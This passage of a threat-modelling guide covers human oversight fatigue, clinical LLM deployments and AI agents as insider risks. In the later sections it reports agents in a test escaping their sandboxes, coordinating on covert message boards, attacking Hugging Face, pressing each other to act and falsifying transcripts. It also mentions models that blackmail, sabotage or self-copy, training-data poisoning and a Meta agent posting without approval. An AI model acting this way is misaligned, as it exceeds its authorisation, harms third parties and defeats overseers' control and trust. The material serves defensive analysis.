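| Information disclosure | A patient left alone in the consulting room copies data from the doctor's computer. | Encryption |
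| Denial of service | Ransomware disables the clinic's network, including the overseers' software. | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege | Malware enters through the scanner's USB port and exploits a flaw in the storage system, so the AI system can read files in a place where it could only write. | Simulated attacks, transparency |

The repudiation example describes tampering, and the paper itself calls it a "tampering attack". The general analysis has a better example, in which a bribed overseer performs a forbidden operation and alters the log to hide it.

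Encryption does little against the information disclosure example, because a computer the doctor has just been using shows its data in readable form. The clinic's own measures are more useful. Staff must never leave patients alone with the equipment, and computers accept only approved USB devices. A device that imitates an approved keyboard may still get past the USB restriction.

In the ransomware example, the scanner can work without the network, so staff could continue emergency examinations while the overseers' software is down, but without effective oversight. A clinic should decide in advance when to allow this. It may be the right choice for a patient who could lose their sight, but a routine check can wait until the software is working again.

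The clinic's doctors both use and oversee the AI system, which also creates a problem even without an attacker. A doctor who reports one of the system's errors may have to reveal that they relied on it and misdiagnosed a patient. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, so that no doctor is the only check on their own work.

### What the threat model leaves out

The analysis is conceptual. Ditz and colleagues don't attack a real oversight system or test their countermeasures, which they call a minimal set for future research to evaluate. They also don't estimate how easy each attack would be or how much damage it would do, although they recommend that practitioners do so. Their list of threats is a good source of questions for a team, but it isn't enough to decide which threats to deal with first.

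The paper says that it addresses the fourth step of threat modelling, checking for anything missed, only implicitly in its discussion. The discussion tells teams to add the software and hardware they actually use, but it does not recheck the diagram. Doing so would probably have revealed a significant gap. The diagram has no data store because, the paper explains, it "did not need this node type", yet several of the repudiation threats depend on an AI system or an overseer altering log files.

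The diagram is general, and teams are meant to add detail in lower-level diagrams. This is reasonable, since oversight varies so much that *Keeping an eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still describes its architectures as not well defined. However, the clinic example places the storage for scans inside the AI system's box. An analyst who did the same with the log could easily miss that the AI system can rewrite the record of its own actions. A team using this threat model should draw the log as a separate data store and check who can write to it.

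Some of the links between threats and assets are also doubtful. An attacker who logs in with an overseer's stolen password deprives the overseer of exclusive use of their account. The paper classifies this as an attack on the overseer's self-control, but the overseer can still choose and carry out their own actions. Requiring a second proof of identity would help with this threat, but training the overseer to resist pressure would not.

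The summary table lists the AI system and the overseers' software as targets of denial of service, but not the overseers. An attacker could also flood overseers with so many harmless alerts that they stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, where people who receive many requests start approving them without scrutiny. Network management would not stop such an attack if each alert looked legitimate.

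### Overseers who fail without an attacker

Ordinary work can also cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, in one approval request per session, replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals.

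Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. For example, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Fatigue also cannot explain the low rate at the start.

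Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was promoting auto mode, in which software checks the commands in the user's place. The testers worked in a test environment where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers, but 13.6 percent may be too low an estimate for people protecting something of their own.

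The software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People rejected only 6 of the 116 that it missed. If people and software had erred independently, people would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which is a problem for a company that relies on a person to catch whatever its filter misses. In practice, though, a filter would also leave people with fewer requests to review, and they might read those more carefully.

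Reviewing fewer requests doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones. Twelve of these participants let the agent read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

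Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the share of overreach that participants allowed falls to about 32 percent. The study also used no real accounts, so participants' bad decisions had no real consequences for them.

Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worse, and about 60 percent of the overreach went ahead. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. It still suggests that a rule protects people better if it settles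 the decision in advance.

People who use agents at work describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents handling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a short setup command looks routine, but the user cannot see what the script will do, so even an alert overseer lacks epistemic access.

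The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions, but this is a correlation because attitudes were not randomly assigned.

Evidence about experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of studies on AI systems that explain their output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who had good reason to finish quickly, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Thirteen studies are too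 few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an eye doctor examining scans would do better than Anthropic's testers.

### Fewer and better checks

More oversight can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. In that model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of an agent's actions. The paper tested this with calculations, not with people.

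Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and 10 of them, spread evenly through the day, are dangerous. A reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment. If the reviewer sees everything, they catch:

(1.25 × 0.17) + (8.75 × 0.05) = about 0.65 dangerous actions a day

If software instead picks out 40 actions that include 8 of the dangerous ones, they catch:

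8 × 0.17 = about 1.4 dangerous actions a day

The reviewer catches twice as many dangerous actions with a tenth of the work, but more than eight a day still go ahead. A company with a reviewer like this would have to rely mainly on limits that software enforces.

The provider of an AI system can warn overseers about automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but the clinic using the system decides how many scans a doctor has to check in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the Act's division of responsibility for this bias between providers and the organisations using their systems as asymmetric. The clinic's threat model should therefore include the doctor's workload, as well as how dull the work is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links overseers' self-control to stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

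Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with experiments that take a lot of resources. A clinic could start with a small test. Testers would add dummy scans with wrong AI results to the doctors' normal work, some early in a shift and some late, and record how many the doctors correct. If the doctors miss more of them late in the shift, the clinic should reduce the number of scans each doctor checks. If they miss just as many early in the shift, fatigue is probably not the main cause, and the clinic should find out whether the screen gives them enough information to spot the error. The testers should also try the stop button.

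## Language models in hospitals and clinics

A hospital that keeps every patient record on its own computers can still harm a patient through a language model's wrong answer. The harm depends on what the model writes, whether a clinician acts on it and how that changes the patient's treatment. A Belgian hospital has published a detailed account of how it protected patient data, and clinics in Kenya have measured what happened to the model's advice.

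### A Brussels hospital keeps its data inside

In 2025, Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant into its electronic patient records. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, explain that the model runs on the hospital's own $400,000 server and that no patient data leaves the hospital's network. When a doctor opens the assistant from a patient's record, the record system issues an access token that limits what the assistant can fetch, based on the doctor's role and the selected patient. The software then gives the model the patient's listed medicines and allergies, up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, and the ten most recent letters and reports from other providers in the region.

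In a one-month pilot with 28 senior doctors, 18 used the assistant daily and 5 gave up soon after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all its doctors, nurses and students. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find or summarise information. About 11 percent of the conversations asked for help with a clinical decision.

The security framework covers confidentiality thoroughly, including hosting, access rights, audits of who opened what, and a formal assessment of the risks to patients' privacy. Staff also test each new model before release. The framework has much less on wrong answers. Each answer lists its sources, and users can rate it and report problems such as omissions. Training materials and unspecified "interface safeguards" are meant to discourage overreliance, but the hospital did not measure how often doctors accepted wrong answers.

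Griot and colleagues also give an incomplete account of what text is stored. They write that the application stores nothing beyond its running session, but the screen shows a history of past conversations, and the team later sorted users' first messages by topic. Some text must therefore remain somewhere, and they give no date for deleting it.

In routine use, people rated fewer than 1 percent of the answers, 90 of them positively and 100 negatively. That is too few ratings to show how often the assistant was wrong. A positive rating can also hide an error. One doctor in the pilot gave a thumbs-up while noting that the assistant had left out the details of an eye operation. Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals review a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

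### One question through four layers

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of controls in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Before a health system deploys a model, they want its staff to check where the model and its training data came from, test the model for hidden triggers and try it on realistic cases. Once the model is in use, each request passes through up to four layers of protection.

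Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a painful knee. Another hospital put her on a blood thinner last year, but nobody added it to her list of medicines, and the letter about it is the eleventh most recent letter from outside the hospital. The doctor asks the assistant whether she takes anything that would make ibuprofen unsafe. If the assistant has Saint-Luc's limits, it would not fetch the letter, so the model could easily answer that she doesn't.

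- **Access control** verifies the doctor's identity and limits how many requests she can send. She is treating this patient, so her request goes through.
- **Input validation** screens the question and the retrieved documents for signs of an attack. There are none, and the screening cannot notice a letter that isn't there.
- **Output governance** checks that any tool the model calls is one it may use. Searching this patient's record is allowed.
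- **Human review** requires a clinician or administrator to approve high-impact actions, such as changing a record or making a referral. The assistant has only written a sentence, so this layer does not apply.

Plain answers go straight to a final filter for harmful content and sensitive information. "No interacting medicines found" contains neither, so it passes. The doctor then prescribes ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. She places the order herself, so the framework does not require anyone to approve it.

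If the assistant had drafted the prescription, the fourth layer would have applied, but the same doctor might have approved it with the same gap in her knowledge. The list of sources would not have helped much either, because it shows only what the model read. The assistant would help more by stating that it had not searched older outside letters. Testers can check this with a dummy patient whose blood thinner appears only in the eleventh letter.

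Other failures can pass every layer. A doctor with valid access to a patient's record may ask about it for a bad reason. A hidden instruction in an imported letter may use wording that the screening doesn't recognise, and change only the text of an answer. The model may also be faulty. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which misinformation in 0.001 percent of the training text made a model more likely to write harmful medical advice. Models corrupted in this way can score as well as uncorrupted ones on standard medical tests.

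Goh and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of the model's performance and safety incidents, which could reveal a pattern of wrong answers. The framework is conceptual, and they say it still needs validation in real health care. Nobody yet knows what share of failures each layer would catch.

### Harmful advice in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but have less training than doctors. In 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a button that sent a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned advice.

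Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 percent) and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Unsuitable medicines were the most common problem. Clinical officers' final notes adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient harmed by the advice.

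The officers also made mistakes without AI. Their notes raised a safety concern in 547 consultations before they asked for advice, and the tool helped to reduce or remove a risk in 118. (The study's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its results count 51 of them as only partly mitigated.)

Reviewers judged that 1,455 of the answers wholly or mostly followed local guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers were among the 1,455. A filter that checked for agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful answers.

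Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers followed 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. Part of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. An audit of the major cases found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could be counted as following such advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant rewriting the notes. Endorsing a mistake is still a failure, because it gives the officer a second opinion in support of the mistake, but it needs a different remedy from advice that persuades a careful officer to do something dangerous.

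The harm figures also depend on individual judgement. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and a second reviewer checked only about a tenth of the records.

Officers' ratings gave little sign of a problem. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers rated 31 percent of the tool's answers between February and October 2024, and that 99.5 percent of those ratings were positive. The two studies covered different mixes of answers, so their rates are not directly comparable. But officers are unlikely to report advice they don't recognise as wrong. In interviews, they mentioned errors they could recognise, such as recommendations for drugs unavailable in Kenya and a cough syrup that the tool mistook for an antibiotic.

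### What the randomised trial could detect

Penda then rebuilt the tool to read the notes as the officer writes them. It shows a green tick, a yellow warning that the officer may open, or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow warning about his heart rate led the officer to listen to his heart, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect.

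The first large study of this version, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered nearly 40,000 visits. It found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the doctors who rated the visits did not know which officers had the tool. The doctors rated written notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 percent in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

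*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher).

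Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but much less so about rare ones. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a trial of 4,693 patients would have about a 63 percent chance of including no such case, but at Penda's 400,000 visits a year the tool would harm about 40 people. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion section warns against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

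A trial like this also measures only the net effect. If the tool prevented 20 treatment failures and caused 20 others, the two groups would look the same. A threat model needs to include the 20 failures the tool caused, because a better design might prevent them without losing the benefit.

### Advice, uptake and harm

The Kenyan studies produced three kinds of count, and a threat model needs all of them.

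| Count | Result in Kenya | Question it answers | Use in a threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 115 of 1,469 consultations | How often is the model dangerously wrong, and about what? | Finding threats and testing new versions of the model |
| Uptake | 67 of the 115 reached the final notes | How often does the clinician fail to stop it? | Judging whether human review works |
| Patient harm | None found on follow-up; no significant difference in the later trial | Are patients worse off? | Judging severity and whether to keep using the tool |

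The first two counts in the table come from the old version of the tool, but the trial tested the new one, so the table can't be read as one continuous chain. The follow-up of the 115 cases could also have missed patients who went elsewhere for treatment. For both reasons, the table doesn't show that harmful advice hardly ever hurts anyone.

A hospital can count harmful advice before anyone can act on it. Korom and colleagues describe a "shadow mode", in which the tool ran during visits and recorded its alerts but did not show them to the officer. Reviewers could examine such alerts before launch. They should also check the green results, because a green result does not prove that a diagnosis is right. Doctors found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of the visits where the tool's final verdict on the diagnosis was green, though the exact share is uncertain because they often disagreed about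 what counted as an error.

Penda measured uptake by tracking how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35 to 40 percent whether or not officers could see the alerts, so showing them had achieved little. After Penda made the tool faster, coached officers and told each one how they compared with colleagues, the rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool. But an officer can also clear an alert by following bad advice, so a lower rate can reflect obedience as well as good judgement.

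In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts assess the advice in 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to it. The experts rated only 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but judged 716 of the responses unjustified. In most of those 716 cases, the officers must therefore have failed to act fully on acceptable advice. A threat model that covers only automation bias would omit this more common problem.

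### Writing the chain down

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose a way to record how an error becomes an injury. An analyst follows one weakness through five stages and gives each stage a measure, a responsible person and a condition that triggers action. For the woman with the painful knee, the record might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Measure | Who is responsible | When to act, and how |
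|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | The software skips the letter about the blood thinner | Share of patients with more than ten outside letters | Records team | If the share is above 5 percent, search more letters |
| AI behaviour | The model reports no interacting medicine | Wrong answers on 50 dummy patients | Assistant's developers | If any answer misses a blood thinner, block questions about medicines |
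| Human and workflow response | The doctor accepts the answer | Share of planted errors that doctors correct | Head of the emergency department | If it is below 90 percent, change the screen or the workload |
| Decision or system effect | She prescribes ibuprofen | Unsafe prescriptions that pharmacists catch | Chief pharmacist | If they rise after launch, check every such prescription |
| Downstream harm | The patient bleeds | Injuries and near misses per 1,000 uses | Patient safety team | After one serious case, suspend the feature and investigate |

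The thresholds are invented, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that each organisation must set its own. The chain's main advantage over an ordinary data flow diagram is that it continues after the answer reaches the screen. It also gives the hospital several chances to stop the same error. For example, asking the patient what she takes would break the chain at the third stage, even if nobody fixed the search.

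The method also covers correct answers that cause harm. If warnings like the one about the baby's heart sent many more children to a specialist, the waiting list might grow until urgent cases waited too long. Counting wrong answers would miss this harm, because every warning could be justified.

Real events are harder to sort into stages than the invented example. Agweyu and colleagues could not be certain that the AI had caused a change in an officer's notes, because the officer might already have planned the change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that events can also skip a stage or loop back. They illustrate their method with the Kenyan studies, but neither study used it. Nobody has yet tested whether the method prevents harm.

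The underlying tools' effects on clinical decisions and patient outcomes are also still uncertain, according to Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*. Testing the pathway method by counting injuries would take a very large study, since simulations after the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would need more than 100,000 patients. A hospital could learn something sooner by planting errors before and after it adopts the method and counting how many reach a prescription.

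## AI agents that act with authorised access

At Saint-Luc and Penda, the model's answer reached the patient only through a clinician. An agent can act directly, using access its organisation gave it, so it can do harm even if no attacker has tricked it and no employee has made a mistake. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test without being told to.

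### The case for treating an agent as an insider

In a memorandum for the US government, Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI system can meet both conditions for insider risk, which are authorised access and the ability to do harm. The government now runs AI models on classified networks, where they can read secret documents and reach restricted systems. In research settings, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and some have lied about what they did. Models also make ordinary mistakes, which can disclose secrets too.

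Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour seen in tests designed to provoke it may not occur in real use. The tests are good evidence of what models can do, but not of how often they would do it in practice.

The memorandum recommends that agencies test each model for misuse of its access in the setting where it will work. It also recommends that they monitor the model continuously, promptly block harmful actions, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and monitoring. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour, so the first recommendation would bring it more work. Testing in the deployment setting is still sensible, because a model that behaves well as a chatbot may behave differently with access to a payment system.

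### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

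According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The note was in a service that agents used to install software. Other agents found it and added their own, and so came to use the service as a message board. By late May, some agents had also reached the internet through a flaw in the service.

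On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July.

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used both login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.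 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to work out the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the codes. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents joined the attack after noting that it was outside their task, and one wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized".

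Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they write that any important removals are noted. The broad account is well supported because OpenAI's own report matches it, but the exact counts are less certain.

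### Which assumptions failed

OpenAI's plan assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate. A diagram of one sandbox would have shown an agent and a software service, but no sign of a link between agents. An analyst can find such links by drawing two copies of the agent and everything that both can reach.

The plan also assumed that agents with permission to use the service would use it only to install software. But in May the agents built their first message board with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them, and they did not need to exploit a flaw. A permission check would have allowed every message. The missing control was a limit on what agents could use the service for.

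Cutting the sandboxes off from the internet was not enough either, because the service had its own connection. The service became a confused deputy, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. The July repairs fixed particular flaws but did not change how the models behaved. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks the first message board existed, and its agents soon found another way to build one.

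People also failed to pass on what they knew. One OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's main advice to other companies is to stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. But the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents will misbehave, because it mostly involved a research prototype working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Still, an office that gives all its agents one login and one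 shared folder is making the same design mistake.

### How an agent differs from an employee

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That works as a definition, but it is misleading when a company is choosing controls.

Requiring two approvals achieves less if both approvers are copies of one AI model, because the copies have the same weaknesses, whereas two employees have different ones. But a company can test one copy thousands of times before it gives any of them access, which it cannot do with a job applicant.

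Agents also work too fast for ordinary supervision. The group of agents at OpenAI sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute, day and night. A manager could not have read them all as they were sent, and a monthly review of access rights would have come weeks too late.

The risk of losing their job or going to prison deters some employees from stealing data. A company cannot sue or prosecute an agent, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. Until that is clarified, a company can at least make one named person responsible for each agent.

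Motives are also harder to judge. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat AI misbehaviour and human insiders separately for AI developers' reports to regulators, but ask about means, motive and opportunity for both. The evidence on motive includes security vetting and past violations for staff, and "honeypot" tests for models, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

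Even a full investigation may leave the motive uncertain. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI put more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Both had the agents' written reasoning, which is more evidence of motive than an employer usually has when an employee steals. But the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. This is another reason to store logs where agents cannot alter them.

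### From an agent's advice to exposed data at Meta

An agent can also cause harm through an employee. In the Meta incident of March 2026, an employee followed advice that an agent had posted without approval, and the resulting change exposed sensitive data to other staff. The Information based its account on internal communications and an incident report.

The agent apparently had permission to post, and the employee had permission to make the change, so security measures aimed at outsiders would not have stopped either action. A company could interrupt such a sequence by letting the agent read the forum but not post there, labelling its answers as unreviewed, or requiring a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive data to more people. The approval requirement would also catch bad advice from a human colleague.

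The agent may not have been the only cause of the incident. Meta's internal report also cited other, unspecified issues, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. Neither account describes the advice, so it is unclear whether a careful employee would have spotted the error.

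### A cause that is neither an attacker nor a user's mistake

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, has a term for events like the one at OpenAI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies now use for AI. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

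The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But a control incident need not involve hacking at all, since an agent might make an unauthorised payment or contact an outsider. The definition would sort some familiar cases as follows:

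| Case | Who directed the harmful action | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak sends out company data | A stranger, by email | No, because an adversary gave the instruction |
| An agent cancels the wrong contract because a clerk named the wrong one | The clerk | No, because the agent did as it was told |
| An agent pays a large invoice twice, against company rules | Nobody | Yes, even if it was an honest error |
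| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody outside the group of agents | Yes |
| Meta's agent posts unapproved advice | Nobody directed the post, but an employee made the change | Unclear, because the post alone may not be "significant" |

The analyst can therefore also ask what each agent in the diagram could do with its access if nobody told it to do anything wrong. An analyst who considers only attackers and careless users would miss the third and fourth cases.

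The definition is harder to apply when agents instruct each other. When one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. That message came from neither the operator nor an obvious adversary. It makes most sense to treat the agents as one group and ask whether anyone outside it gave the order.

Investigators also need the agent's complete input to rule out a hidden instruction. In its press release, NSA (2026) uses a looser description that covers significant actions "outside of the user's intent". EchoLeak would count under that description but not under the agencies' definition. Companies comparing incident figures should check which wording each has used.

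The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Some are ordinary security advice, such as least privilege. Others are specific to agents: operators should state the limits of each task, restrict communication between agents, and expect agents to find misconfigurations often.

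The agencies also want companies to record near-misses, meaning events that could easily have become control incidents. OpenAI's June alert was more than a near-miss, because agents had already gained administrator rights over the software service. An agreed severity scale might have made the on-call staff less willing to let the test continue, but the agencies leave developing one to future work.

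### Identities, credentials and the power to stop

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case that month in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that companies should treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access can err or be compromised, and that the controls on what a model can reach and do should therefore sit outside the model. Microsoft sells AI and security products, so the advice suits its business, but the incident at OpenAI supports it. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), Nadella added in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

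Suppose the purchasing department from the first example runs 20 agents. If they use the clerks' logins, the company cannot tell from the log whether a clerk or an agent cancelled a contract. If the agents share one login, the company cannot tell which agent cancelled it, and cutting off one means cutting off all 20. If each agent has its own identity, the company can tell which one acted and cut off only that agent. It can also keep a list of approved agent accounts and investigate any account not on it. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

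Each agent's credentials should cover only its task. An agent that drafts a notice to one supplier might get a credential that opens that supplier's folder, cannot send email and expires after an hour. Issuing such narrow credentials takes work, and staff will have to wait when an agent needs extra access. Narrow credentials also protect less if agents can share what they find. If 20 agents can each open a different folder and all share a notice board, each agent can in effect read all 20 folders. The analyst should assess the access of the whole group as well as each agent's.

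Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down any model in the middle of a task. But OpenAI's staff considered stopping the test in June and decided against it. A company also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a stop. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that specifies how to respond to particular events, with software to carry out the responses automatically. For the purchasing agents, one trigger might be any attempt to create an account.

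An agent's credentials may also still work after the agent is stopped. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator rights. A stop procedure should therefore cancel the agent's credentials and clear its stored data after saving a copy as evidence. It should also record which actions the agent finished. Otherwise, if an agent is stopped partway through 300 payments, staff could be unable to tell which suppliers have been paid.

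A company can rehearse this with a harmless agent and a dummy account. Testers start several copies of the agent, have one save its credential in a shared folder, and tell the person on duty to stop them all. They then measure how long it takes every copy to halt and check whether the saved credential still works.

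## NIST, OWASP and MITRE frameworks: what they cover

A company can take many of its threats and controls from published sources. NIST publishes a catalogue of controls, OWASP lists of leading risks, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The OWASP lists and MITRE catalogue help a team identify what can go wrong, and the NIST catalogue helps it decide what to do. All of them cover attacks much more than they cover the people who check or act on an AI system's answers.

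### NIST's controls, adapted to AI

US federal agencies choose their security and privacy controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. Each control has a code and a name, such as AC-06, Least Privilege. Agencies start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay then adapts the controls to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can pick controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws.

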